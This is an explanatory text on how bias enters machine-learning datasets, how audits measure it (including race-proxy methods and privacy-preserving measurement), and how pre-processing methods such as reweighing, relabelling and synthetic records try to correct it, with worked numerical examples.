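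Someone who knew the 60% figure could divide group B's scores by it. But nobody can work out that figure from the labels alone, because they would look the same if 18% of the group needed help and doctors recorded every case. To tell the two situations apart, somebody has to examine people recorded as healthy.

### Past decisions as labels

Sometimes the label is a past decision about an applicant rather than an attempt to measure need or ability. A model that fits these labels well will copy the decision-makers' preferences along with their expertise.

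St George's Hospital Medical School in London did something like this long before machine learning was common. Around 1979, a member of its admissions staff wrote a program to screen applications initially, and adjusted it until its results matched the human selectors' 90% to 95% of the time. By 1982 it was screening every initial application. In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality, the UK regulator at the time, found the school guilty of discrimination. The program could deduct 15 points for a non-European name, and it deducted three points on average from women. As many as 60 of the roughly 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview because of their sex or origin.

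This program did not strictly learn from data, since a person set its weights, but it had the same aim and test of success as supervised learning. The school took the program's agreement with its selectors as evidence that it worked, but the program discriminated because it agreed with them. It did make the discrimination easier to prove, because investigators could read the weights.

Amazon's résumé-rating tool learned its weights from data, but public evidence about it is limited. In October 2018, Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported, citing five people familiar with the project, that a team had begun work in 2014 on software to rate applicants from one to five stars. The team built 500 models, which learned to recognise some 50,000 terms from past résumés, which came mostly from men. The models marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as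 in "women's chess club". They favoured verbs more common on men's résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon's engineers made the models neutral to the terms they had found, but could not be sure that the models would not sort candidates unfairly in other ways. The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The case is good evidence of how a model can pick up a preference from past hiring, but it is hard to judge how large the effect was because nobody has published the tool's error rates.

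### Annotators' opinions as labels

When no past decisions exist, developers often pay people to label examples. Hate-speech filters learn from posts that these annotators marked as offensive or harmless. Annotators may misread a dialect they don't speak. Sap, Card and colleagues looked for this in widely used collections of labelled tweets in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019). They used an existing model to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English, a dialect in which some words that outsiders find rude can be friendly. Tweets in the dialect were more likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive".

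Sap and colleagues then trained classifiers on the collections. One classifier flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9% of those in white-aligned English. Even in these figures, a tweet counted as inoffensive only if the annotators had labelled it so. If they had wrongly marked some harmless tweets in the dialect as offensive, the classifier was scored as correct for repeating the mistake, as in the under-recording example.

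A higher rate of "offensive" labels could reflect differences in the tweets' content rather than annotator error, so Sap and colleagues ran an experiment on the annotators. They asked paid workers to rate the same tweets, and told some workers a tweet's probable dialect or its author's likely race. Workers with this information were significantly less likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive. Since the tweets were the same, the difference must have come from how people read them.

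Labels also vary with who the annotators are. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) found that more conservative annotators, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. If a developer uses the majority label for each tweet, that label therefore depends partly on whom the labelling company hired.

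### Outcomes that nobody observes

A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them, just as a bank sees repayments only on the loans it made. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in their 2017 paper *The Selective Labels Problem*. The people who decide who gets a label often know things that the dataset does not contain, so the problem is more than a shortage of labels.

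Suppose 100 self-employed people with identical forms apply to a bank. A loan officer meets them, lends to the 50 with full order books and refuses the rest. Five of the 50 default. Had the bank lent to the others, 20 of them would have defaulted. The forms don't mention order books, so a model trained on the bank's loan records learns that self-employed applicants default 10% of the time, when the rate for all 100 is 25%. The model has learned P(default | features, approved), but the bank wants P(default | features). The two are guaranteed to match only if the officer's decisions depended on nothing but the recorded features and chance.

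The error can also disadvantage a group. If officers turned down good applicants from one district out of prejudice, the file would contain few or no loans that could prove them wrong. A bank notices when a borrower defaults, but it has no record showing that an applicant it refused would have repaid.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) partly gets around this problem, using New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. Cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more defendants than others. The outcomes were known for the people whom lenient judges had released. The researchers used a model to select which of these people would have been jailed, until the share in jail matched that of a stricter judge, and then compared the results. They didn't have to guess any outcomes, because everyone the model selected had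 been released by a judge.

They also ran a wider simulation, estimating some of the missing outcomes. It suggested that a model could reduce crime, measured mainly by failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, while also reducing racial disparities in who went to jail. Selective labels therefore do not always prevent researchers from evaluating a model, but the comparison with lenient judges can test only decisions to jail more people. It cannot test a model's decision to release someone whom even the lenient judges kept in jail.

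### Predictions that choose the next data

Missing outcomes do more damage when a model's own predictions decide where people look next. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). They used an urn of coloured balls as a simple model of software that sends police to wherever the records show most crime. With two districts, A and B, it works as follows:

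1. The urn holds one ball for each past incident, coloured by district.
2. Each day the department draws a ball at random, sends a patrol to that district and puts the ball back.
3. If the patrol finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.
4. The next day's draw uses the enlarged urn.

Suppose the two districts have equal crime, and a patrol in either finds an incident half the time. Because of past patrolling, the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B. Over the next 200 days, about 120 patrols go to A and find 60 incidents, and about 80 go to B and find 40. The urn now holds about 120 balls for A and 80 for B. The department has twice as much data, but 60% of its recorded incidents are still in A. In any single run, this share would drift by chance before settling, but it has no tendency to move towards the true figure of 50%.

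If the districts differ even slightly, the error grows. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 12% of the time in A and 10% of the time in B, and each district starts with 100 balls. On average, when A's count grows by some factor, B's grows by that factor to the power 10/12. When A has 6,400 balls, 64 times its starting count, B has about 3,200, or 32 times its starting count. B then gets a third of the patrols although it has 45% of the crime, and its share of patrols keeps falling towards zero. With a gap this small, B's share takes about 83,500 patrols to fall to a third, which is a little over two years for a department that sends out 100 a day.

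This happens because the department counts the crimes it finds without adjusting for how heavily it patrolled each district. Ensign and colleagues propose making each find less likely to add a ball if the district gets many patrols. In the first example, each find in A would add a ball with probability 40%, B's share of the urn, and each find in B with probability 60%, A's share. The 60 finds in A and 40 in B would then add about 24 balls each, which matches the equal crime rates.

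Residents also report crimes, and their reports depend less on where police patrol. Ensign and colleagues found that adding these reports to the data weakens the feedback loop but does not remove it. The reports help little with offences that people seldom report, such as drug use. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac ran a published predictive-policing algorithm on Oakland's drug-crime records. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

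Both of these studies are simulations. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018) examined a field trial in Los Angeles in which patrols followed either an algorithm's map or a human analyst's on randomly chosen days. It found no significant difference between the two in the racial make-up of arrests. This is evidence against the algorithm having made arrests more skewed than the analysts did. We can learn less from it about the loop itself, because the analysts also worked from records of where the police had already found crime.

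## How can a dataset be checked for bias?

An auditor looks for faults in the data itself, ideally before anyone trains a model on it. The auditor can count how many people from each group are in the data, compare labels between groups, test how reliable the labels are and find out whether people agreed to be included. The arithmetic is mostly simple, and the usual obstacle is that nobody recorded which group each person belongs to.

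### What an audit can measure

An auditor can check for representation bias by dividing a group's share of the dataset by its share of a reference population. Women made up 10% of the imagined bank's loan records and 50% of its online applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.2. The same records would seem representative if the auditor compared them with the machinery dealers' customers. The best reference population is the people the model will make predictions about, and a national census may be a poor substitute.

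Comparing labels by group is just as easy but harder to interpret, since the default rates in the bank's file are not enough to explain the gap between women and men. A gap is a reason to investigate how the labels came about. Equal rates can also mislead, because under-recording in one group can cancel out a real difference.

If people labelled the examples by hand, the auditor can have two of them label the same examples and measure how often they agree. Raw agreement overstates their consistency when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 100 of 1,000 posts as offensive, and 50 of these are the same posts. They agree on 90% of the posts, but two people who each marked 10% at random would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible: (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Even a kappa of 1 would not rule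 out bias, because annotators who don't know a dialect may all misread it in the same way.

An auditor checking photographs may first have to work out people's sex, age or skin tone from the pictures, and software that does this makes mistakes. Suppose it mistakes 30% of women for men and 1% of men for women. In a collection with equal numbers of each, it would classify only 35.5% of the people as women (half of 70% plus half of 1%). In *Fairness is in the details*, Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025) therefore account for the quality of this step in the statistical tests they use to audit face datasets.

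Most data files don't show whether anyone consented, so auditors look in the documentation. *TEDI* (2025) is a set of indicators for comparing dataset documentation. The indicators include whether a document mentions an independent ethics review, a process for removing records and separate figures for important groups. A badly made dataset can still have documentation that mentions all of these.

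### An audit of 60 datasets

In *On responsible machine learning datasets emphasizing fairness, privacy and regulatory norms* (2024), Mittal, Thakral and colleagues turned such checks into scores. They surveyed over 100 datasets, dropped those that were very small, withdrawn or impossible to obtain, and scored the remaining 60, of which 52 were of faces and eight of chest X-rays. Their preprint, *On Responsible Machine Learning Datasets with Fairness, Privacy, and Regulatory Norms* (2023), gives the formulas and every dataset's results.

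The fairness score runs from 0 to 5 and covers sex, skin tone, ethnicity and age. For each attribute, "inclusivity", r, is the fraction of a fixed list of subgroups that appear in the dataset at all. "Diversity", v, measures how evenly the examples divide among the k subgroups that do appear, whose shares are p₁ to pₖ:

v = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₖ ln pₖ) / ln k

This equals 1 when the shares are equal and falls towards 0 as one subgroup comes to make up nearly all of the data. The fairness score is the sum of r × v over the four attributes, plus up to one point for the reliability of the labels. For reliability, a face dataset gets 1 if the people pictured labelled themselves, 0.67 if a classifier labelled them and 0.33 if annotators judged by appearance.

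Suppose a dataset records only sex, as judged by annotators, and contains 75% men and 25% women. It covers two of the three listed categories for sex (male, female and other), so r = 2/3. The 75/25 split gives v = 0.81, and the fairness score is 0.67 × 0.81 + 0.33 = 0.87. With equal numbers of men and women, the score would rise to 1.00.

The privacy score starts at 6 and loses a point for each kind of revealing annotation: names, sensitive attributes such as sex or race, accessories such as hats, objects such as credit cards, locations, and medical conditions. The compliance score gives one point each for institutional approval, the consent of the people in the data, and a way for them to have their data removed or corrected. A dataset gets no point for anything not documented in its paper, web page or code repository.

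| Dataset | Fairness (out of 5) | Privacy (out of 6) | Compliance (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 2.71 | 5 | 1 |
| FairFace | 2.54 | 5 | 0 |
| Casual Conversations | 1.56 | 5 | 3 |
| Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (from *Gender Shades*) | 1.33 | 4 | 0 |
| LFWA | 1.33 | 3 | 0 |
| Caltech 10K Web Faces | 0.00 | 6 | 0 |

The average fairness score was 0.96, and about nine in ten datasets scored 2 or less. The average compliance score was 0.58, and about nine in ten scored 1 or less. The X-ray collections scored higher on fairness than the face collections (1.34 against 0.90), but the two scores aren't directly comparable, because the X-ray collections got the full label point if a medical professional had made or checked the annotations and none of it otherwise.

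Casual Conversations, a video dataset from Facebook, came first overall. Three of the study's seven authors worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company. However, staff at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur ran the experiments, and the dataset ranked first largely because it alone earned all three compliance points, which outsiders can check.

Newer face datasets scored only slightly better than older ones. The 25 released up to 2015 averaged 0.87 for fairness and 0.56 for compliance, while the 27 released from 2016 to 2021 averaged 0.93 and 0.63. The higher averages of the four datasets from 2021, 1.51 for fairness and 1.25 for compliance, may not mark a turning point, because the four from 2020 averaged only 0.76 and 0.25.

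Mittal and colleagues also describe a "fairness-privacy paradox". A dataset that records people's sex or ethnicity loses a privacy point, but without those records nobody can tell whether it is balanced. Its makers could publish only the totals for each group, which would be enough to calculate the fairness score. But developers would then lack the labels they need to measure a model's errors by group and to use most methods for reducing those errors.

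### What the scores leave out

Some of the results are odd. Caltech 10K Web Faces consists of web photographs with no recorded consent, yet it gets full marks for privacy because nobody annotated them. Its fairness score is zero for the same reason, which means its balance is unknown rather than bad. The benchmark that Buolamwini and Gebru built to test performance on darker-skinned women scores 1.33, partly because it records neither age nor ethnicity. A dataset loses one privacy point for annotating names, the same as for annotating hats, although Mittal and colleagues regard names as potentially the most serious leak.

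The label score is also debatable. Mittal and colleagues rank classifiers above human annotators because classifiers are consistent. But a classifier can be consistently wrong about one group, as the commercial products were about dark-skinned women, and an auditor who relied on its labels would miscount that group.

The formula treats equal shares as ideal, which its designers call a simplifying assumption. They note that a group whose faces are harder to classify may need more than an equal share, and that the score does not detect duplicate images. The score also cannot detect a label that reflects prejudice or a bad proxy, such as health costs used in place of health needs.

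In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) tested whether datasets that score relatively well produce fair models. They audited five face datasets with similar measures, picked the two most balanced, UTKFace and FairFace, and trained identical models on them to classify faces as male or female. The UTKFace model recognised 83% of white women as women but only 55% of Black women, although UTKFace had the best fairness score of all 60 datasets in the earlier audit. For the FairFace model, the figures were 79% and 65%. Each model was tested on images from its own dataset, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, but either set shows that a high rank does not guarantee a fair model.

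### When nobody recorded the group

Many datasets about loans, jobs or taxes do not include race. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, but it also generally bars them from collecting it for credit other than mortgages. For mortgages, they must collect and report it. Privacy rules can also limit collection. Stanford HAI's *The Privacy-Bias Trade-Off* (2023) describes how data minimisation, the principle of collecting no more personal data than a task needs, can conflict with fairness, and uses the US government as its main example. Asking people to volunteer their race often yields little data. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have reported theirs in its survey, and they may differ from those who have not.

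Auditors in the United States therefore often estimate race from names and addresses. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts with the proportion of people with a given surname who belong to each group, taken from census tables, and adjusts it for where the person lives. For surname s, area g and group r,

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / (the sum of the same product over all groups).

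Suppose half the people with a particular surname are Black and half are white. Of the country's Black residents, 4 in 10,000 live in a certain area, compared with 1 in 10,000 of its white residents. The probability that someone with that surname in that area is Black is then (0.5 × 4)/(0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 80%. If the two residence rates were swapped, the probability would be 20%. A variant called BIFSG also uses first names.

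The formula assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. This is not quite true, because relatives often share a surname and live near each other. People who do not fit the averages are also easy to misclassify. *STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG has an overall error rate of 15.1% on Florida voters and often misclassifies members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as white.

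The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used such estimates of race in car-loan discrimination cases, starting with one against Ally Bank in 2013. Critics questioned whether guesses about race could justify such large penalties. Colorado's draft rules for testing insurers also include the method.

### How wrong guesses distort a measured gap

North Carolina's voter register contains names, addresses and the race that voters report, so researchers can use it to check methods that guess race from names and addresses. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, applied one such method, BIFSG, to 1.85 million of these voters and put each in the most likely racial group. Of the people it classed as Black, 74% had reported that they were Black. Of all the voters who had reported that they were Black, it classed only 65% as Black and 32% as white.

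They then gave each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. Premiums averaged $2.66 a month more for voters who described themselves as Black than for those who described themselves as white. Misclassification should shrink this gap, because the group classed as Black includes 82,036 white voters, who lower its average, and the group classed as white includes 140,072 Black voters, who raise its average. If every voter had the average premium of their self-described group, the gap between the guessed groups would be $1.71.

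But when Xin and colleagues compared the actual premiums of the two guessed groups, the gap was $3.42. The method uses people's addresses, which also affect premiums. Black and white voters are more likely to be misclassified when they live in areas where the other group is the majority, so the comparison is partly between neighbourhoods. Adjusting for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment brought the estimates closer together, but the gap was still larger with the guessed labels ($2.27) than with the reported ones ($1.74).

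Guesses about race can also make a gap look too small. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024) found in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* that BISG understated racial gaps in small-business loan approvals by 43%. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) gives the underlying figures as 1.4 percentage points with BISG and 2.3 with race estimated from images. The image-based figure is also an estimate, so the 43% is less certain than a comparison with applicants' self-reported race would be.

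An auditor can improve on assigning each person to one group by counting someone with an 80% probability of being Black as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) showed that this is accurate only if race is unrelated to the outcome among people whose names and addresses the method treats as the same.

Suppose 50 Black and 50 white applicants share a surname and a neighbourhood, and the method correctly gives each of them a 50% probability of being Black. The bank approves 20 of the Black applicants (40%) and 30 of the white ones (60%). The weighted count assigns each group 25 approvals out of 50, so it shows no gap. If the bank had favoured Black applicants within the neighbourhood, the weighted count would have hidden that too, and could have overstated their disadvantage across the whole city.

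Statisticians can correct some of these errors by making further assumptions. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) presents a method called BIRDiE, which removed about 80% of the bias in one test on North Carolina voters. It assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome once race, location and other recorded factors are known. That may be reasonable in a study of who claims a tax deduction, but it would fail in a study of hiring if the recruiter discriminates against foreign-sounding names. Without such an assumption, the data are usually compatible with a range of possible gaps between racial groups, and an honest audit would report that range.

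### Objections to holding the data

Asking people directly would avoid most of these errors, but it would create a file of sensitive information. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* why LinkedIn was reluctant to build one. Someone might identify individuals from published totals, or later use the data to discriminate. Members might lose trust in the company. These harms would fall hardest on the people the measurement is supposed to protect, and they grow as the company collects more data and keeps it longer.

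LinkedIn now measures racial gaps without keeping a table of its members' races. Its system works roughly as follows:

1. The team that tests for fairness takes the survey answers and randomly changes some of them, then combines them with BISG probabilities for the members being tested.
2. The product team supplies its model's scores and outcomes in encrypted form, and the two teams match members using identifiers that both have encrypted.
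3. The fairness team adds up the encrypted values, weighted by the race probabilities. The encryption scheme allows this without decrypting anyone's record.
4. The product team decrypts only the totals, and the system deletes the data on individuals.

The random changes in the first step protect the people who answered the survey. With six categories, the system keeps the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 5), where a smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε were ln 5, it would keep about half the answers and change each of the rest to a random one of the other five categories. Someone who saw a single record after this step couldn't be sure what the member had said, but an analyst who knows the probabilities can still estimate the totals.

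Osoba and colleagues describe a working system, so a large company can evidently manage the cost and complexity. But encryption does not make the data on race more accurate. For most members, race is still a guess that relies on census tables from 2010.

### Article 4a of the EU AI Act

European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, originally made an exception so that providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, could use these data to look for bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, replaced this with a broader exception, Article 4a.

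The first paragraph of the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* covers providers of high-risk systems. They may use special-category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if they meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the provider protects it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonyms in place of names.
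3. Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the provider documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. The provider's records explain why using the data was strictly necessary and why other data would not have worked.

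The second paragraph extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of all other AI systems and models. They must meet the same six conditions, and the bias they are looking for must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A city that uses software to score permit applications could rely on this paragraph. But the paragraph "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction". Providers of high-risk systems do have a duty to look for bias, under a different article on data quality.

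The EU's data protection authorities, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, gave a joint opinion on the European Commission's draft in January 2026. They accepted that the need to detect bias can justify using sensitive data, but were concerned that companies might abuse a permission covering every kind of AI system. They wanted lawmakers to limit it to cases where bias could do serious harm, and to keep the strict necessity test, which the draft had relaxed. The final text requires strict necessity in both paragraphs.

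Some of the safeguards may make audits harder. The ban on access by other parties seems to leave little room for an outside auditor to examine the records, and once a company has deleted them, nobody can repeat its analysis. The article may also give a lender that never asked its customers about their ethnicity a legal basis for asking, but customers can still decline to answer.

### Collecting data with consent

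A company can also build a dataset from people who agree to take part. Sony AI did this for FHIBE, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, which Alice Xiang and colleagues described in *Nature* in November 2025. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants consented to this use of their pictures, were paid and can withdraw later. They also reported their own age, ancestry and pronouns, so an auditor doesn't have to guess these from a face.

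The detailed annotations can help explain a gap in accuracy as well as measure it. Some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and the researchers traced part of this gap to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group.

This approach costs far more per picture than scraping the web, because Sony AI had to find participants through suppliers, pay them and check what they sent. That keeps the dataset small. If the 1,981 people were divided evenly by sex, by the nine ethnic categories in the audit of 60 datasets and by six adult age bands, each combination would contain about 18 people. One more mistake in such a group would raise its error rate by more than five percentage points. People who volunteer to be photographed may also differ from those who don't.

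FHIBE is for testing models and is far too small to replace the millions of scraped images developers usually train them on. A developer can use it to discover that a model works badly for some group, but would have to examine the training data to learn why.

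## How do methods that change the data work?

When an audit finds that a dataset has too few records of some group, or gives its members fewer favourable labels, a developer can alter the data before training, which researchers call pre-processing. In-processing changes the training, for instance by adding a penalty for unequal selection rates to the error that the algorithm minimises. Post-processing adjusts a finished model's output, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group. A pre-processed dataset works with almost any learning algorithm, and the team that holds the data can prepare it without access to the model. An in-processing method has to suit its algorithm, and a customer who has bought a finished model can usually only post-process.

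Every pre-processing method assumes something about what is wrong with the data. If the assumption is false, the method can leave the bias in place or add new errors.

### Collecting more data

More data helps when a group has too few records. Suppose a bank has records of only 100 loans to women, 20 of which ended in default. The bank would estimate women's default rate at 20%, with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/100), or 4 percentage points. With 400 records the standard error would be 2 points, and with 1,600 it would be 1 point. Halving the error takes four times as many records, so the first few hundred help most.

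This remedy assumes that the new records will be sound, unlike those of the branch managers who recorded false defaults for women.

A dataset may have almost no records for some combinations of sex, ethnic group and age, even if each category looks well covered on its own. Database researchers have developed algorithms that find these gaps and work out which records to collect to fill them, taking the cost into account.

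Collecting more data was the most common remedy in practice, according to interviews cited in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, a survey of the field by Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022). One interviewee questioned whether it was fair to single out certain groups for extra data collection. This remedy is hard to study because researchers mostly work with public datasets that they cannot add to.

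### Resampling

A developer who cannot collect more records can copy or drop existing ones. To balance its file, the imagined bank could drop 8,000 of the men's 9,000 records or add eight copies of each of the women's 1,000. Dropping records discards information about men. Copying adds no information about women, and because an unusual borrower would appear nine times, a flexible model might learn her peculiarities as if they were a general pattern.

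Resampling assumes that the existing records represent the group well but are too few. The women in the bank's records came through farm machinery dealers and may not resemble the women who now apply online, and copying those records would not make them more representative. Having equal numbers of records for women and men would not close the gap in labels either, since 20% of the women's records would still be labeled "defaulted".

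### Reweighing

Reweighing does close the gap in labels, by making some records count for more than others in training. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, measured discrimination in a dataset as the difference between two groups' rates of positive labels. They wanted to reduce it to zero without changing the overall share of positives. Each record gets the weight

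weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination of group and label if group and label were unrelated. The denominator is the share that actually has it. Suppose group A has 60 people, 36 with positive labels, and group B has 40 people, 12 with positive labels. In total, 48 of the 100 people have positive labels.

| Records | Number | Weight | Number × weight |
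|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | 36 | 0.60 × 0.48/0.36 = 0.8 | 28.8 |
| Group A, negative | 24 | 0.60 × 0.52/0.24 = 1.3 | 31.2 |
| Group B, positive | 12 | 0.40 × 0.48/0.12 = 1.6 | 19.2 |
| Group B, negative | 28 | 0.40 × 0.52/0.28 ≈ 0.743 | 20.8 |

Before weighting, 60% of group A and 30% of group B have positive labels. After weighting, the rate is 48% in both groups (28.8/60 and 19.2/40). The groups keep their total weights of 60 and 40.

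During training, the algorithm multiplies each record's error by its weight, so least squares would minimise the sum of wᵢ(r(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². A mistake on a positive record from group B then counts twice as much as the same mistake on one from group A. For algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders draw a new sample in the same proportions, which here would be about 29, 31, 19 and 21 records. In a variant called preferential sampling, they copy or drop the records closest to the border between positive and negative, because they expect discrimination to have affected those cases most.

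Reweighing does not correct labels. If ten of group B's 28 negative labels belong to qualified people whom a prejudiced manager rejected, the model still trains on those ten wrong labels, at about three-quarters of their former weight. If all 28 labels are right, the weights hide a real difference between the groups. The formula uses only the four counts in the table, so it gives the same weights in both cases.

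Kamiran and Calders meant the method for both prejudiced and accurate labels. In one of their scenarios, employers have favoured white men for senior posts, so the labels reflect prejudice. In another, the labels are accurate, but ethnicity helps to predict who will repay a mortgage because it is associated with whether a borrower's family could help after a job loss, which the bank can't observe. Using ethnicity this way might be profitable but would be illegal.

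Equal rates in the weighted data do not guarantee equal rates in the model's predictions. Suppose the only feature is whether someone has a degree. In group A, 40 people have degrees and 30 of them have positive labels, while in group B, 12 have degrees and 8 of them have positive labels. Without weights, a model would give people with degrees a score of 73% and everyone else 21%. With weights, the scores would be 70% and 24%. At a threshold of 50%, reweighing changes no decisions, because both models select everyone with a degree, which is 67% of group A and 30% of group B.

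Reweighing would do much more if the model's only feature were a postcode that revealed each person's group. The scores would then change from 60% for group A and 30% for group B to 48% for both. Reweighing works best when a model relies on group membership or a close substitute for it, and less well when a feature predicts the label within each group but is more common in one of them. The documentation of AIF360, IBM's fairness toolkit, describes reweighing as a way to "ensure fairness before classification". That is accurate only if fairness means demographic parity in the training data, which does not guarantee that the model's decisions will be fair.

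### Relabelling

Relabelling changes the labels themselves. Kamiran and Calders call their version "massaging". It works as follows:

1. Train a preliminary model on the original data and use it to score everyone.
2. Calculate how many pairs of labels to change: M = (the gap in positive rates) × (size of group A) × (size of group B) / (total number of people).
3. In the group with fewer positives, change the M highest-scoring negative labels to positive.
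4. In the other group, change the M lowest-scoring positive labels to negative.
5. Train the final model on the altered data.

In the example with 100 people, M = 0.30 × 60 × 40/100 = 7.2, which the method rounds up to 8. Group A then has 28 positive labels out of 60 (47%) and group B has 20 out of 40 (50%), so the rounding leaves a small gap that now favors group B.

Kamiran and Calders proved that no method can equalise the rates with fewer changes if the total number of positives must stay the same. Ignoring the rounding, the changes affect 14.4% of the labels. A model that predicted every original label correctly would lose 14.4 percentage points of accuracy if it had to select both groups at the same rate. That is a real loss only if the original labels were right, and Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on accuracy is debatable when a biased process produced the labels.

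*Pre-processing Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook, presents relabelling as an attempt to mitigate historical bias. Relabelling makes most sense when the labels are past decisions and prejudice decided the borderline cases. It would be a poor choice for the imagined bank, because the bank's labels record whether borrowers defaulted. In its file, 20% of the 1,000 women and 10% of the 9,000 men defaulted, so the formula gives M = 0.10 × 1,000 × 9,000/10,000 = 90. The bank would change 90 women's labels from "defaulted" to "repaid" and 90 men's labels from "repaid" to "defaulted", which would give both groups a default rate of 11%.

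Only 50 of the women's labels were false, so the bank would record at least 40 women who defaulted as having repaid. It would also record 90 men who repaid as having defaulted.

Other methods choose the labels differently. Hort and colleagues describe one that compares each person with the most similar people in the data, so that similar people end up with similar labels. This method assumes that the recorded features capture everything relevant to the decision. Another method keeps the recorded label but adds a column for an unbiased label, which an algorithm estimates by grouping similar records.

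### Altering the features

A developer can change the information the model uses to predict the labels, rather than the labels themselves. The simplest way is to delete columns. When Kamiran and Calders removed only sex from US census data, the gap in a decision tree's predictions barely changed, going from 16.5 to 16.7 percentage points. They therefore also tried deleting the columns most closely correlated with sex. Deleting a column also removes useful information, so they treated this approach as a baseline for better methods to beat.

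A less drastic method keeps the column but adjusts its values until the groups have similar distributions, while preserving each person's rank within their group. Suppose the median income is €36,000 among men and €30,000 among women. After a full adjustment, a man earning €36,000 and a woman earning €30,000 might both have a recorded income of €33,000.

This treats the difference between the groups as irrelevant to the decision. That is reasonable for a test that underestimates one group's ability, since a person's rank within the group may be more informative than the raw score. It is harder to justify for income, because the women's lower incomes at the imagined bank were real and did make loans harder to repay. The bank would also have to convert new applicants' incomes in the same way, so it would need to know their sex. Kamiran and Calders wanted to avoid this in their own methods.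 They considered it contradictory to use a sensitive attribute in decisions that are not supposed to depend on it, and noted that doing so could create legal problems.

### Learned representations

Some methods replace each record with a new set of numbers chosen by an algorithm. *Pre-processing Algorithms* explains the earliest of these, by Zemel and colleagues. The algorithm creates a small number of prototypes, which are artificial people who each represent a cluster of real ones. It then gives each real person x a probability of belonging to each prototype. With vₖ for the features of prototype k and d for distance, the probability is

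P(k | x) = exp(−d(x, vₖ)) / (the sum of exp(−d(x, vⱼ)) over all prototypes j).

Closer prototypes get higher probabilities. If there are only two prototypes, at distances of 1 and 2 from someone, the probabilities are about 73% and 27%.

The algorithm adjusts the prototypes to balance three aims. On average, people from both groups should be equally likely to belong to each prototype. The prototypes should preserve as much of the original information as possible, and they should predict the labels. If the algorithm fully achieves the first aim, a model that uses only the prototypes will select the two groups at equal rates, because a person's prototype carries no information about their group. Many later methods pursue a similar aim by training a second model to predict each person's group from the new numbers, and changing the numbers until it predicts poorly.

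Learned representations rely on an algorithm to separate information about the group from information the decision needs. When the two overlap, as sex and income do at the bank, the developer has to choose how much of each to give up. The method also uses the recorded labels as if they were correct, so the managers' false defaults would still influence the prototypes. And it makes decisions harder to explain, since a rejected applicant learns little from hearing which prototype was closest.

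### Synthetic records

A developer can also invent records. SMOTE, a common method, takes a record from a small group, finds similar ones and creates a new record between them. From two women who repaid their loans and had incomes of €24,000 and €30,000, it might create a third with an income of €27,000 and the label "repaid". The invented records are more varied than exact copies. But the new woman's label is an assumption, and records created between those of known borrowers can't show how a different kind of borrower would behave.

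Other methods generate a new dataset. One first estimates a causal network, a diagram of which columns influence which others. Someone then has to decide which of those influences count as discrimination, so that a developer can remove them and generate new records from the altered network. At the bank, a direct link from sex to default would be an obvious one to remove, but a link that runs from sex through income to default is harder to classify. The generated data depends on that choice and on whether the original diagram was right.

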